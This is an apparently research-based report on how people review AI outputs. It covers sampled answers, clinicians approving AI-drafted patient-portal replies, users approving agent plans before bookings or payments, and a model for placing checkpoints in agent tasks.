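Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot, "Can I check a suitcase for free?" The application generates five answers. Four give a free allowance of one 23 kg bag, and the fifth gives a fee of €60. The semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. Five matching answers would score 0, and five different ones about 1.61.

| What the interface shows | What the traveller reads | Main drawback |
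|---|---|---|
| The majority answer | One answer | Hides the disagreement |
| The majority answer, marked "4 of 5 agree" | One answer and a label | Looks like an 80% chance of being right |
| Both versions, with the difference highlighted | Two answers | Leaves the traveller to decide |
| All five answers | Five answers | Repeats the same allowance four times |

Showing both versions is probably the best choice here, with a link to the airline's baggage rules so that the traveller can check which is right. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar design that shows the two most common answers and the share of outputs that gave each. That share is not the probability that the answer is right. To estimate that probability, the developer would have to check how often answers given by four outputs out of five were correct on similar questions.

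The fifth answer might also be correct. The traveller didn't mention the fare, and the airline might include a bag with standard tickets but charge €60 for one with basic tickets. It would then be useful to show "Standard fare: included. Basic fare: €60", because the traveller knows which ticket they bought. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a teacher whose agent correctly looks up aquarium prices but assumes that every pupil lives in the state. The teacher could check every step and still miss this, because the price for non-residents isn't on the screen.

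In a test of the idea, 48 people read data analyses by an AI agent. They rarely thought of alternative analyses themselves. Seeing several made them rely less on one extreme result, though they also reported more mental effort. Most of these benefits and drawbacks diminished when the display grew from three analyses to nine.

### Reading costs and useful variety

A 180-word passage from Lee and colleagues takes up to 45 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and three take up to two and a quarter minutes. A second answer might still be worth the traveller's time. If an error costs €60, the first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the second exposes half of those errors, then reading the second saves an average of €3. But checking the baggage rules might take no longer, and would also catch errors that both answers share.

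The 13 researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), who compare outputs as part of their work, often sampled five to ten and found the resulting block of text overwhelming too. The paper introduces GROVE, a display that merges shared wording into a single graph that branches where the outputs differ. In three studies with 40 to 47 participants each, the graph was better for judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but a plain list was better for finding specific differences, which someone checking a fact needs to do.

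Merging several answers into one saves reading but can hide the differences between them. *LLMartini* (2025), a tool that compares and combines several models' outputs, cut users' workload from 59.7 to 40.6 on a 100-point scale and reduced the time they took. But when it merged long outputs, it sometimes left out details, and some users went back to read the originals.

Several drafts of an email can be useful even if none contains a mistake. Someone declining an invitation may want to choose between a brief reply, a warm one and a formal one. If the application groups drafts by meaning and shows only one from the largest group, the user loses that choice, because all three drafts decline the invitation. The application should hide near-duplicates and keep drafts that differ in tone or length.

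Sampling several drafts doesn't guarantee much variety. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for biographies of made-up historical figures, most of the characters were called Elara and most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern. Asking for brief, warm and formal versions of an email is likely to produce a wider choice than asking for the same email three times.

Most emails contain facts that should stay the same across drafts, even when the style varies. If two drafts propose a meeting on Tuesday and the third proposes Thursday, the difference is probably an error, and a user comparing them for tone could easily miss it. An application could compare names, dates and amounts across the drafts and highlight any that differ. This check wouldn't catch a wrong day that appears in all three drafts, so the user would have to notice it.

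## AI drafts that doctors approve before sending

Doctors and nurses now review AI-drafted replies to patients' medical questions. They usually see one draft per question, and a mistake they miss can harm the patient.

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their clinic between visits. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the number of messages rose by 157% with the pandemic and has stayed high, and clinicians often answer them after working hours. To reduce this load, some hospitals have connected a language model to their patient records. When a patient writes, the model drafts a reply from the message and usually some details from the patient's chart. The clinician sees the draft next to the message and can edit it, send it as it is, or discard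 it and write a new reply.

A doctor who presses "send" is confirming the draft, much like a user approving a flight. The conditions for review look much better here, because the doctor is an expert and can read the whole draft in under a minute.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested this review in a 2025 simulation published in npj Digital Medicine. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

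- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, though one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child.

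Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinician who edited a draft also checked it properly.

Even so, 95% of the physicians afterwards called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, though the researchers didn't vary the number of errors to test this.

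The study was small, and because no real patient was at risk, the physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. All of them worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the blood clot if they had written their own replies.

### How dangerous the errors are

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, a 2024 study in The Lancet Digital Health, examined how dangerous AI drafts would be if doctors sent them unedited. TechTarget reports that the researchers used GPT-4 to answer 100 hypothetical patient messages and had six radiation oncologists answer them too. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to Hu and colleagues.

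If clinicians caught a third of those, as in the simulation, nearly 5% of the replies would still be dangerous. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different kinds of messages and clinicians discard most drafts in practice.

Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used patient-record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from two hospital-managed systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected these drafts to need less editing. Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time, and they caution that their results don't establish safety.

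Better drafts might make reviewers less careful, but the replies patients receive could still be safer overall. Suppose the share of drafts that are dangerous fell from 7% to 2%, and the share of those that reviewers catch fell from a third to a tenth. Dangerous drafts that reach patients would then fall from 4.7% to 1.8% of all drafts.

Once a reply is sent, the patient is the only person left to catch a mistake. They may miss it, because they probably wrote without knowing the answer and the reply comes from their own doctor. A clinician who notices the mistake later can send a correction, but it could arrive too late for a child with ketoacidosis, who may need treatment within hours.

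### Why reviewing differs from writing

A doctor who writes to the parent of that child from scratch starts from the symptoms and has to think about their cause. With the draft, the doctor starts instead from a text about stomach viruses. Every sentence in it may be true, but it doesn't tell the parent to get urgent care. To notice this omission, the doctor has to work out what the reply should contain, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

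Real messages at Stanford offer weak support for this explanation. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automatic error checker on 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded, so the clinicians were fairly good at avoiding bad drafts. Obvious faults, such as a wrong name in the greeting, were less common in the used drafts. Missed escalations, where the reply should have sent the patient for more urgent care, were relatively more common, but only by 1.1 percentage points, or a message or two at most.

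Drafts also tend to leave out questions that the doctor would have asked. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with expert clinicians' replies to real patients' messages. With no special guidance, drafts from three small open models covered on average only 26% of what the clinicians had written, and 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The models were particularly weak at asking for further information. A draft can seem complete even when it leaves out a question such as whether the patient is taking their antibiotics.

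Two good doctors may answer the same message differently, so low overlap doesn't mean the rest of a draft was wrong. The amount of data is also easy to overstate. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but the researchers set aside about 144,000 for training, and the three test sets contained 700 messages in total.

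A draft also changes what the doctor treats as the default. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye doctors in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For some questions they wrote the answer themselves, and for others they edited a draft by GPT-4o or told the model what to change. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Another doctor said that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

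When the doctors edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. They did catch some plain errors. For example, the model answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation, and one doctor corrected this to yes.

Even so, the drafts made the answers better. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts. The edited drafts also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. Doctors writing from scratch averaged only 90 characters per answer, and one recalled worrying that they were forgetting something.

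Doctors also leave things out when they write their own replies, so a draft can prevent some omissions while making others harder to notice. Drafts probably help most with routine questions, where the model can supply a standard list of advice, and may help least when the right reply depends on connecting one patient's symptoms, as with the blood clot and the sick child.

### How often clinicians use drafts, and what they save

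In most of the live GPT-4 trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, though they used about 36% in one follow-up that added nurses. A later study in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), followed 75 healthcare workers from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. At Stanford, clinicians used 132 drafts, about 8% of the sample.

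*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials also edited nearly every draft before sending it. They may be more careful than the physicians in the simulation, but the simulation showed that someone can edit a draft and still miss the error.

The evidence on time is mixed. In a 2024 trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. A 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, but clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion.

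TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts in New York shortened turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds. But the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. If 100 messages arrive, 20 get a reply, and four of those replies use the draft and save 20 seconds each, the total saving is 80 seconds. Glancing at each of the 100 drafts for just one second would take 100 seconds, more than the time saved.

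Sharma and colleagues' timings help explain where any saving comes from:

| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |

Editing a draft took doctors about as long as writing an answer from scratch. They saved time on the drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each. Any remedy that makes doctors examine those drafts more closely will reduce the time savings that make the tool worth using.

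### Marking doubtful passages

One remedy is to direct the reviewer's attention to the parts most likely to be wrong. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this with 140 Accenture employees, who used ChatGPT's output to write two executive summaries of company profiles. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes the highlighting tool, in which purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources, orange marked possible errors, and blue listed prompt items missing from the output.

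Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that people who saw highlighting in all three colours caught more errors and omissions than people who saw none, but took longer. Highlighting only errors and omissions gave the best balance between accuracy and time. The researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, reports that highlighting could improve accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken. Chakraborty is an Accenture executive and the task was unrelated to medicine, so the result needs an independent test on patient messages.

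The blue list is the most interesting feature for doctors because it makes some omissions visible. If a parent mentions that a child is unusually thirsty and the draft ignores it, the list could show "thirst". It couldn't show a symptom the parent never mentioned but the doctor should have asked about.

Highlighting also depends on software that can find the errors. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of their checker with a physician's review of 100 drafts. The basic version found 29% of the specific errors the physician had identified. The better version, which could consult similar messages and the replies clinicians had sent, found 58%. However, 75 of the better version's 134 warnings didn't match the physician's judgement, and each false alarm takes time to dismiss. This version also often missed violations of the clinic's own procedures, some of which were unwritten.

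When software marks possible errors in a draft, reviewers may assume that the unmarked text is fine. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors it marks but only 10% of the others. If the software marks 58% of all errors, reviewers would catch about half overall, up from a third without highlighting. If it marks 29%, they would catch 31%, slightly fewer than without highlighting. The 80% and 10% are invented, and a hospital would need to measure the real rates before relying on such a tool.

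### Making the doctor decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. For example, the software might hide its recommendation until the user has entered their own. Buçinca and colleagues tested such features in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

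That experiment predates ChatGPT and tested recommendations rather than drafted letters. The later MIT and Accenture experiment used generated text, but the highlighting appeared along with the text, so participants didn't have to commit to a view first.

If doctors had to write a complete reply before seeing the AI draft, the tool would slow them down. Going by Sharma and colleagues' timings, a doctor would spend 52 seconds writing the reply and perhaps another 21 reading the draft.

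A quicker check would be to ask the doctor one question before showing the draft, such as "Does this patient need to be seen today?" The doctor would then have to consider the symptoms before reading what the draft says about stomach viruses. If the doctor chose "yes" and the draft contained no urgent advice, the software could point out the mismatch. Answering might take five seconds, but the question wouldn't help a doctor who clicks "no" out of habit. This design is only an illustration, and a hospital should test it before adopting it.

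### Asking for reasons

The doctor could instead explain the approval after reading the draft. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes "reasoning probes", short questions that appear at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The proposal is for people supervising AI agents, but it suits patient messages well. A doctor approving the reply about the child would have to write something like "this is a viral infection", and might then notice that nobody had ruled out diabetes.

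Mitchell and colleagues did not test the probes, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The probes also take time, since typing a 13-word reason at 40 words a minute takes about 20 seconds, as much as the average time saved in New York. After many messages, a doctor might start pasting in the same reason every time.

Asking only about risky messages would take less time, but someone or something has to identify them. A model that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug when drafting a reply may make the same mistake when deciding whether to ask. A nurse or a fixed list of warning symptoms would be a more independent check, but a nurse's time costs money and a list would flag many harmless complaints.

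Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. In a clinic, the software would have to keep planted errors from reaching patients, and correcting the errors would take doctors' time.

Judging one doctor would also take many planted errors. If a doctor catches three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Pooling results from 50 doctors would give the hospital a much better estimate of its overall catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff.

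## Approving a plan before an assistant books or pays

The user of an agent that books flights or pays bills has to decide before the result exists, whereas a doctor who checks a draft reads exactly what the patient will receive. One option is plan approval, in which the agent lists the steps it intends to take and waits for the user to accept or change the list before carrying out any of them. This interrupts the user once instead of at every step and lets them catch errors in the plan before the agent acts on them.

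*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited through Prolific, using an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model.

### How the experiment worked

Each task had up to four stages:

1. The agent wrote a numbered plan. Each main step had sub-steps with details such as dates and amounts.
2. Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps.
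3. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, such as booking a flight, and filled in the details.
4. Some participants checked each action before it ran. They could let it proceed, tell the agent what to change, or choose the action and enter its details themselves.

The study used a simulation, so no one spent real money. Its four groups had 60 to 64 people each. One group could edit the plan, one could check the actions, one could do both and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan, including those who couldn't change it.

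The researchers took the tasks from an existing test set. Nine people rated the risk of ten candidate tasks. The researchers labelled the top five high-risk and the rest low-risk, then kept three from each group.

| Task | Risk | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and sell 5,000 dollars for euros | High | Faulty: puts both trades in one step |
| Check a credit card debt, pay $12,000 towards it and check upcoming bills | High | Faulty: never looks up the full card number |
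| Book a TV repair for 6 p.m. tomorrow | High | Faulty: has a surplus step at the end |
| Set a weekday alarm and change Thursday's | Low | Correct |
| Book a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and a return that night | Low | Correct |
| Plan a week in Japan, with hotels under 10,000 yen a night | Low | Correct |

All three high-risk tasks in the experiment had faulty plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so the results can't show whether people check plans more carefully when the risk is higher.

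He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and detail. They counted an execution as accurate if the actions produced the right result, ignoring harmless extras such as an additional flight search. They counted a participant's trust as "calibrated" if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. Participants also reported their workload on a standard questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

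### People trusted faulty plans as often as correct ones

Participants in the two groups that couldn't edit plans judged the same six plans, so their answers are easy to compare. Based on the reported rates, they trusted both the faulty and the correct plans 87% of the time. More of them trusted the faulty repair plan (94%) than the correct flight plan (85%). If saying "no" to a faulty plan counts as catching it, they caught faulty plans about 13% of the time.

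This measure is a little unfair to the participants. They were asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but He and colleagues compared their answers with the quality of the plan. The faulty credit card plan still gave the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was often reasonable. The currency plan is a better test because it never worked unless someone changed it, and about 84% of the people who couldn't edit it still trusted it.

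He and colleagues think the plans misled people by looking plausible. Each had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". The paper's abstract lists this as one of two main findings, saying that users can "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. "Mistrust" is confusing here, since the problem was that people trusted the plans when they shouldn't have.

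### Where taking part helped

The other main finding is that these agents can work well when the plan is good and the user helps carry it out where necessary. The table shows the share of participants in each group who got the right result.

| Task | Neither | Edited plan only | Checked actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
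| TV repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages, which don't differ significantly. With about 60 people in each group, a figure near 50% could easily be off by 12 percentage points.

In the currency task, the agent made only one of the two trades because the plan put both in a single step. Participants could fix this by pressing a "Split step" button, and the tutorial had explained the rule, but few succeeded. People who could only check the actions couldn't fix the plan, because the interface didn't let them add a step once execution had begun.

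For the Japan trip, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking the agent's actions helped significantly here, but more than three-quarters of the people who checked them still ended up with the wrong result.

This was the only task in which checking actions significantly improved accuracy. The alarm and flight tasks also had good plans, but the agent almost always completed them correctly by itself. The abstract therefore makes the evidence for its more hopeful finding sound broader than it is.

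Being able to edit the plan increased participants' mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking the actions increased their effort. Participants who edited plans were less confident in them, but their trust was no better calibrated.

### A repair visit and a flight

The repair booking shows how easily someone can approve a bad plan. The agent proposed to get the user's contact details, find an authorised Sony repairer, book the visit, and notify the user of the reservation number. It had no action for sending notifications, so it could not carry out the last step, however helpful that step looks. In the run that He and colleagues print, the agent sent the repair request a second time instead. Outside a simulation, the user might have had two appointments.

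To prevent this, the user had to delete a step that looked sensible. Doing so required knowing which actions the agent could take, and the interface listed these only in a window the user had to open.

The flight-booking task shows that people can make a good plan worse by editing it. The agent's plan had four steps: search for the outbound flight, book it, search for the return flight and book that. When participants could edit this plan, its average score fell from 5 to 4.6 in one group and 4.8 in the other. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't include these edits, but across all tasks participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times.

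Suppose a user deletes the step "Search return flight ticket" because the next step already covers booking it. The shorter plan reads just as well, but it no longer includes the departure city, the date or the word "evening", which were in the deleted step. The agent also has to book a return flight without having searched for one.

Edits like this seem to have caused the losses. When He and colleagues left out the plans that editing had made worse, people who edited only the plan got the right result 94% of the time for the alarm and 100% for the flight, about the same as when nobody took part.

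### When editing does more good than harm

The rule for confirmations at the start of this report assumed that a question could be useless but not harmful, apart from the cost of answering it. Editing needs an extra term. Let q be the share of plans that are faulty, f the share of faulty plans that editing rescues, and h the share of good plans that editing ruins. Editing raises the overall success rate when q × f is greater than (1 − q) × h, which simplifies to:

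**q > h / (f + h)**

Among people in the experiment who didn't check the actions, editing fixed 10% of the currency plans and reduced success on the alarm and flight tasks by an average of 13 percentage points. As a rough estimate, editing would therefore improve overall success only if more than 57% of plans were faulty. Among people who also checked the actions, editing fixed 13% of the currency plans and reduced success on the alarm and flight tasks by an average of 4 points, so the threshold drops to about 24%.

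These thresholds come from only three tasks, and some of the differences behind them may be chance. They also give equal weight to a wrong alarm and a wrong currency trade. But the general pattern matters for newer agents, because if a better model writes a faulty plan only one time in twenty, users who edit plans this badly will do more harm than good.

A user who reads a plan and asks about anything odd can't damage it in this way. Better tools might also make editing safer. He and colleagues suggest showing, beside each step, the action the agent would take, so that users can see what an edit changes. In the flight example, a user who deleted the search step would see its action disappear. Participants also asked for an undo button.

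### Microsoft's Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype's plan approval as "co-planning". The agent first asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows a plan in an editor. The user can change the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the agent write a new plan. The agent starts work only after the user accepts the plan. If it later needs a different plan, it asks for approval again.

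In one example, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is unambiguous, but the agent doesn't know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger. A user who knows this can correct the plan in a few seconds.

In Magentic-UI, accepting the plan doesn't approve every action in it. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never asks before one that is never irreversible, such as scrolling. A click might be harmless or might place an order, so a language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

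Mozannar and colleagues got their main measured results by running the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, with other language models simulating the user.

| Set-up | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user that had extra information about each question | 51.9% |

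This shows that good advice helps the agent, but not that people would give it, because the simulated user's extra information included a human-written plan for solving each question. That simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and the test combined co-planning with help during the task, so it doesn't show how much the plan review contributed. GAIA's tasks are questions to answer rather than purchases to make, so mistakes lose no money.

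Twelve real people also used Magentic-UI for an hour each, running three tasks at once, including a pizza order. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, and several said writing out a plan was easy. But some found the plans wordy, and three were disappointed that the agent didn't adopt their changes. Half the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the basket, while several wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new version of the plan after asking for the change themselves.

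Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure how many errors these participants caught, but the participants' comments suggest that people don't always step in when they notice a problem. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website.

### Getting people to question a plan

Cognitive forcing might help with plans as well as with drafts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested it with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before reading the AI's draft, some had to identify assumptions behind its plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both and some did neither.

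Asking participants about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase their mental workload. Also asking them about changing a step may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so designers who relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective question.

Before booking the flight, an assistant could ask, "This plan assumes you are travelling tomorrow. Is that right?" Ghosh and colleagues tested writing, where the AI had already produced a draft that the user could reject without consequence, so their experiment doesn't show that the same question would prevent a wrong booking.

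Attention may also fade over a long session. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, a separate team (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had 13 people at a research lab repair plans that could contain errors. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up a plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their repairs. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. As participants got tired, they began to accept plausible results without checking them, while their trust in some of the tool's features grew.

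The same team also tested how well a language model revises a plan on request. On mathematical tasks, the revised plan led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% when it saw just the part that needed changing. When rewriting the whole plan, the model occasionally altered steps that nobody had asked it to change. A user who asks for a morning flight should check the rest of the plan too, and software could help by highlighting the changes.

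### What a plan can't show

In the London to Amsterdam request, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday but asks to fly out and back tomorrow. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the trip doesn't fit the meeting, and the date may be a mistake. The plan counted as correct because it followed the request, but a real traveller might see "tomorrow" in it and realise that the date was wrong.

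The participants had no meeting to attend, so the experiment can't show how often people with a real meeting would notice this kind of error. Plan approval seems best suited to catching such errors, because travellers have better information about their purpose than the agent has. The low catch rates in the experiment may therefore understate how useful plan approval is to people planning real trips.

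Other errors don't exist yet when the user approves the plan:

| Error | Could the user see it in the plan? |
|---|---|
| The agent has misunderstood the purpose of the trip | Yes, if the plan states the purpose or the dates |
| The plan leaves out "morning" | Yes, if the user remembers asking for it |
| One step contains two payments | Yes, but only a user who knows how the agent works would see a problem |
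| The agent later clicks 3 May instead of 3 June | No |
| The fare rises before the agent pays | No, unless the plan sets a maximum price |
| The agent chooses an unsuitable itinerary | No, because it hasn't found the itineraries yet |

A top-scoring plan does not guarantee the right result. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 235 of the 717 tasks with such a plan ended in the wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent got a detail of an action wrong, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Based on the reported rates, the Japan trip accounts for at least 108 of the 235 failures, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to other tasks.

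An agent can also depart from a plan the user has approved. Mozannar and colleagues often found that Magentic-UI did more within a step than the step's description implied. One participant asked for weekend prices, but the agent chose Monday's. Longer plans could describe the actions more exactly but would take longer to review.

Limits in the plan would help catch some of these errors. If the user approves "a morning flight for no more than £150", ordinary software can compare the fare with that limit just before payment and stop the agent if the fare is too high. To catch a £120 flight on the wrong day, the software would also need the intended date, or the user would have to check the actual booking before paying.

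Microsoft's newer prototype, the successor to Magentic-UI, relies more on these later checks. According to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, it plans one step at a time, which makes it easier to change course when something goes wrong. It still pauses for approval at critical points such as payments and logins. The announcement doesn't list the plan editor among the features kept from Magentic-UI. An agent that plans this way has no complete plan for the user to approve at the start, so the user can only notice a misunderstanding of the goal while the agent is working.

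### Results that may depend on the older model

The success rates in *Plan-Then-Execute* are probably out of date. Newer models are much better at producing valid actions, so checking each action would now prevent fewer failures. The currency failure also depended on the rule that each step becomes one action, but Magentic-UI's agents can take several actions within a step.

People caused the damage by editing plans they didn't fully understand, so it depends less on the model. But an agent that could notice a missing search and restore it would make such edits less harmful.

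People still tend to accept plausible work from models newer than GPT-3.5. In interviews and other early research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people described their everyday use of AI, and their checking often lapsed without their realising it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected users' accounts of agents failing at both planning and execution, recommends interfaces that help people check how an agent has interpreted a task.

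Making an agent's work easier to inspect may not make people judge it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer, and could rely on the agent too much when its overall process seemed reasonable. The researchers then built an interface for reviewing that work. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

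## Choosing when an agent should stop and ask

Approving a plan doesn't protect the user if the agent clicks the wrong date ten minutes later. To catch that mistake, the user needs checkpoints, and someone has to decide where in the task to put them. At a checkpoint, the agent stops and asks the user to check the work so far.

### How people look for an agent's mistake

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents in three existing products (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) over 40 trials. In all 40, participants compared the final screen with their request. In 35 they then searched the agent's history for an error, and in 33 they corrected one. The researchers call the full sequence confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

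The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what had happened on the screen. In a travel task, the list included "click July 4th" for the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. A user who read only the list would have missed the error, so a checkpoint has to show the page as well as the agent's account.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent let them take control of its screen at any moment, but six said they were still unsure when to look. Checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant said that if they had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself".

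### The expected time to the next checkpoint

Horvitz's rule evaluates one question at a time. In a long task, the value of each question depends on the others. For example, a check after step 4 is less useful if the user has just checked step 3. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model that chooses all the checkpoints together to minimise the time it takes to finish the task correctly.

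Each step has its own probability of success, and one error spoils every later step. If the agent picks the wrong dates, for example, the booking is wrong even if the hotel is good. The chance that the work is still correct after several steps is therefore the product of their probabilities. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i, and the agent next stops after step j. Confirming the result takes some time whether or not it is right. If it is right, the task continues from step j. If it is wrong, the user returns to the last verified step and inspects the later ones in order until they reach the first error, at step m. The agent then redoes steps m to j, and everything before step m counts as verified. The expected time is:

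**T(i, j) = confirm + P(all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose steps i+1 to m + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]**

The sum runs over every step m at which the first error could occur. V(j) is the lowest expected time to finish the task once the user has verified j steps. The formula leaves out the time the user spends explaining the correction because every error needs correcting eventually, so that time doesn't affect where the checkpoints should go.

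Closely spaced checkpoints cost more in confirmations. Widely spaced ones mean a longer search for each error and more work to redo.

With 16 steps and a compulsory check at the end, there are 32,768 possible schedules. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by solving smaller versions of the problem first and reusing the answers. It starts at the last step, where the only option is to check at the end, and moves back one step at a time. At each step, it compares the possible next checkpoints using the values of V already found. For 16 steps, this takes 136 calculations.

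### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each confirmation takes one unit of time, as does inspecting or redoing a step.

Start with four verified steps. The user pays one unit to confirm step 5. There is a 15% chance that it is wrong, in which case the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and the user is back in the same position:

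**V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))**

This gives V(4) = 1.53. With three verified steps, the agent can either stop after step 4 or go straight on to step 5. Going straight on has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Cost after the confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 72.25% | None |
| Step 4 wrong | 15% | 1 inspection, 2 redone steps, then V(3) again |
| Step 5 wrong | 12.75% | 2 inspections, 1 redone step, then V(4) |

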